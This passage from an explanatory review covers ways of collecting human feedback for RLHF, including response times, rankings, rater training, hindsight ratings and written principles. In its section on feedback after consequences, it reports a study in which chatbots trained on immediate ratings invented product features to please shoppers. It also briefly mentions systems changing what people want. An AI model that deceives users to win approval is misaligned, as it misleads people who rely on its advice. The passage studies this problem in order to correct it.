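The proof relies on the strong assumptions that people decide as the model describes, that their rewards are weighted sums of known features, and that they all share the same boundary. If some raters are more cautious than others, the estimate of b approaches the boundary of the least cautious. If a rater needs twice as much evidence as the least cautious, the method would then count that rater's strong preferences at less than half their real strength. Even a constant reading time distorts the basic estimate of b, although Echenique and colleagues give a version that corrects for it. A rater who clicks without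 reading would seem to have a very strong preference.

Besides running simulations, the researchers tested the methods on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a small sum today and a larger one up to a year later. They compared each method's estimate with the average of the participants' individually fitted preferences. With 5,000 choices, the standard Bradley-Terry estimate was already close, pointing about 6.5 degrees away from this average, and the estimate from response times reduced the gap to about 3.6 degrees.

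*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses response times to learn from fewer comparisons, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses them to adapt a system to new people. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each rater's choices by speed, so it only has to assume that a given rater chooses faster when the preference is stronger. In simulations, it matched the standard method with 61–83% of the data. But response times didn't help when 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers, perhaps because these raters also had to state how strong each preference was and justify it.

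Agreement between raters was a better signal of preference strength, and using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. However, this took four judgements per comparison, and raters can also agree because they share a bias.

### Repeated questions and rankings

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that no statistical method can separate lasting disagreement from indecision using only anonymous forced choices. Designers could ask the same raters twice, because those with a firm preference will repeat their answer, while those who choose at random will change it half the time. Designers could also let raters decline to choose.

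Rankings of three or more answers can reveal different types of rater. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In another population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations, so single choices from anonymous raters look identical. The full rankings show that everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the other, which matters to a developer looking for a compromise.

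Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that pairwise choices can't identify the types of rater in a population, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument for giving raters three possible responses instead of two.

More detailed answers aren't always better, though. *When Less Is More* (2025) finds that simple comparisons can recover the right ranking faster than graded ones, especially when the differences are small compared with the noise. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment, asking raters whether a preference was slight or clear raised the benchmark score by only 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

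### Training raters and rewording the question

Designers can try to influence people to give feedback that fits a given formula, instead of looking for a better formula. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a delivery game. Participants were taught how many points everything in the game was worth, then asked to compare clips of play. The aim was to make them judge clips either by summed reward or by regret, the two formulas compared earlier. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect.

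| Change | Target formula | People with / without the change | Did choices move towards the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's summed reward | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Show each clip's regret | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
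| Teach it in one game, test in another | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | Regret | 10 / 10 | No |
| Ask which path has better immediate outcomes | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) |
| Ask which path reflects better decision-making | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly |

Showing people the numbers isn't practical, because designers would already need to know the reward function to calculate them. Training is practical, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to focus them on expected outcomes. The question instead moved people's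 choices significantly towards regret.

Choices that fit the assumed formula better didn't always lead to a better reward function. People who had learned to judge by summed reward followed that formula more closely, but the reward functions inferred from their choices performed relatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity that can remain when people compare summed rewards.

These changes could improve the measurement of people's preferences or alter the preferences themselves. In the experiment, the value of everything in the game stayed fixed, so only people's reports of it changed, and the researchers could check the result. With real raters, nobody knows the true reward function, so a good fit between a model and their choices proves little. For example, if designers told raters always to choose the longer answer, the choices would fit a simple formula perfectly but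 reveal nothing about what the raters want.

A narrow question can still fairly measure part of what people value. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing when judged by summed reward, but buying the ticket was a mistake when judged by regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgement. They also cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system, so even a neutral question may not record a stable preference.

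### Feedback after the consequences

People often rate advice before they know how it will turn out. *RLHS* studied this with a chatbot that advises shoppers about products whose features only the chatbot can see. A language model played the shopper, simulated the outcome of each purchase and rated the advice. Chatbots that learned from ratings given straight after the conversation sometimes invented features, for example by telling a shopper who wanted 8K resolution that a product had it.

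The alternative is to collect the rating after the shopper finds out whether the product meets their needs. This outcome is simulated, and it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. An exaggerated claim can raise the shopper's expectations but not the simulated quality of the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting those expectations, even if the simulation is inaccurate. The researchers tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people.

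| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not reveal the difference between the chatbots. The task suited hindsight feedback, however, because each shopper had a clear requirement and soon learned whether the product met it. The results of career advice may take ten years to appear, and simulating them would be much harder. Hindsight feedback also fails if the system changes what people want, as happened with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

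### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

Developers usually train language models with both demonstrations and comparisons already. Raheja and Pochhi describe how developers first train a model to imitate good answers, then use it as the reference policy for RLHF. The demonstrations affect what the system tends to write, but they don't correct mistakes in the reward model.

A method could also infer a single reward function from both demonstrations and comparisons, using the framework of Jeon and colleagues. Comparisons have a known choice set, which demonstrations lack. In the earlier example, a driver took a 50-minute road, and a method that didn't know which other roads she had considered gave a 47% probability that she liked short drives. If the method then asks her to choose between the 30-minute and 50-minute roads and she picks the shorter, the probability rises to 87%. The comparison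 doesn't help if the same mistake affects both kinds of evidence. If she wrongly believes that the 30-minute road is dangerous, she will avoid it in the comparison too.

### Choosing where people demonstrate

Designers can also choose situations in which a person's behaviour is more informative. Villin and colleagues first ask for demonstrations in each available environment, then pick whichever environment should reveal most about the rewards that are still uncertain, based on how much a change in those rewards would change the best policy there. In simulations with sets of 100 mazes, a version that chose this way from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100.

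Skalse and Abate identified the risk that a reward function learned in one environment will fail in another. Collecting feedback in varied environments reduces this risk, but it can't reveal a reward that doesn't affect behaviour in any of the available environments.

The simulated people followed the assumed rule exactly, which made some strange mazes useful. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In these mazes, the simulated people wandered at random, which showed that all the squares they could reach were worth the same, whereas real people might stop moving.

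The guarantees of Villin and colleagues also cover people who are slightly mistaken about their goals, as long as each person's behaviour in every environment fits a single reward function close to the true one. Collecting more demonstrations will not remove the extra error these mistakes cause. If the only mistake is in β, the bound on this error grows with the square of the relative mismatch, so a 20% mismatch allows four times as much error as a 10% one. The guarantees may not cover short-sighted people, because the same short-sightedness can look like different preferences in different mazes.

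### Written principles instead of inference

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) argues that designers should infer less from behaviour and rely more on principles stated in advance. Many errors in human data don't shrink as the data grow. Some people never take part, and those who do may tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, or to pick the first or last option. A system's answers can also influence the human judgements used to train the next one.

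Their other main argument is that people are better at agreeing on rules for rational choice than at following them. Most people agree that preferences shouldn't be circular, yet experiments keep finding that people make circular choices. One remedy is to infer the preferences that follow from a person's answers so far, and never ask about those pairs of options.

This guarantees consistency, but the result can depend on the order of the questions. The rater in the earlier example preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. If the method first asks her about A and B, then about B and C, it infers that she prefers A to C and ranks A first. If it starts with B and C, then asks about C and A, it infers that she prefers B to A and ranks B first.

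Rodemann and colleagues also compare two ways of generating text from the same language model. The first scored higher on a formula that rewards coherence and variety, and the second scored higher on similarity to human writing. Human judges preferred the first method's text 66% of the time for coherence and 59% for fluency, so similarity to human writing can be a poor guide to quality. But this conclusion rests on asking people which text they preferred, a kind of evidence the researchers distrust.

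People must also write the principles and interpret them. Research cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that raters have wide discretion when they apply principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and that their judgements often differ. For example, a rater swayed by a confident tone may sincerely find confident answers more helpful.

Written principles make normative assumptions visible, so people can dispute them more easily. Principles probably work best for rules that most people accept. They are less suited to matters of taste, where designers would still have to find out what each person likes.

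### Costs and assumptions

| Option | Assumption it replaces | What it assumes instead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response times | Win rates show how strongly people feel | Quick choices mean strong preferences, and raters are equally cautious | Almost nothing to record |
| Repeated questions | An even split means indifference | People with a real preference repeat their answer | More answers from each rater |
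| Rankings of three or more | All raters share one reward function | People can rank several answers reliably | More reading for each rater |
| Training raters | People already judge by the formula | People can apply the formula to new tasks | Time and fatigue |
| Rewording the question | People already judge by the formula | People understand the question as intended | Almost nothing, apart from testing |
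| Hindsight feedback | People can predict how advice will turn out | The outcomes are realistic, and the system hasn't changed what people want | Simulating outcomes or waiting for them |
| Demonstrations with comparisons | Designers know what options the person considered | The same values guide both kinds of behaviour | Collecting two kinds of data |
| Choosing environments | Behaviour in one place reveals enough | People make similar small mistakes everywhere | Setting up varied environments |
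| Written principles | Behaviour reveals values | People write and apply the principles well | Agreeing on them and revising them |

The signals that are easiest to collect do little about a bias that raters share. Raters swayed by a confident tone may choose quickly, repeat their answers and rank consistently, so response times, repeated questions and rankings could all make the bias look like a strong preference. Hindsight feedback could expose the bias if confident answers led to worse results. Designers could also write a principle telling raters to ignore tone, but they would have to suspect the problem first, and raters would have to be able to follow the instruction.
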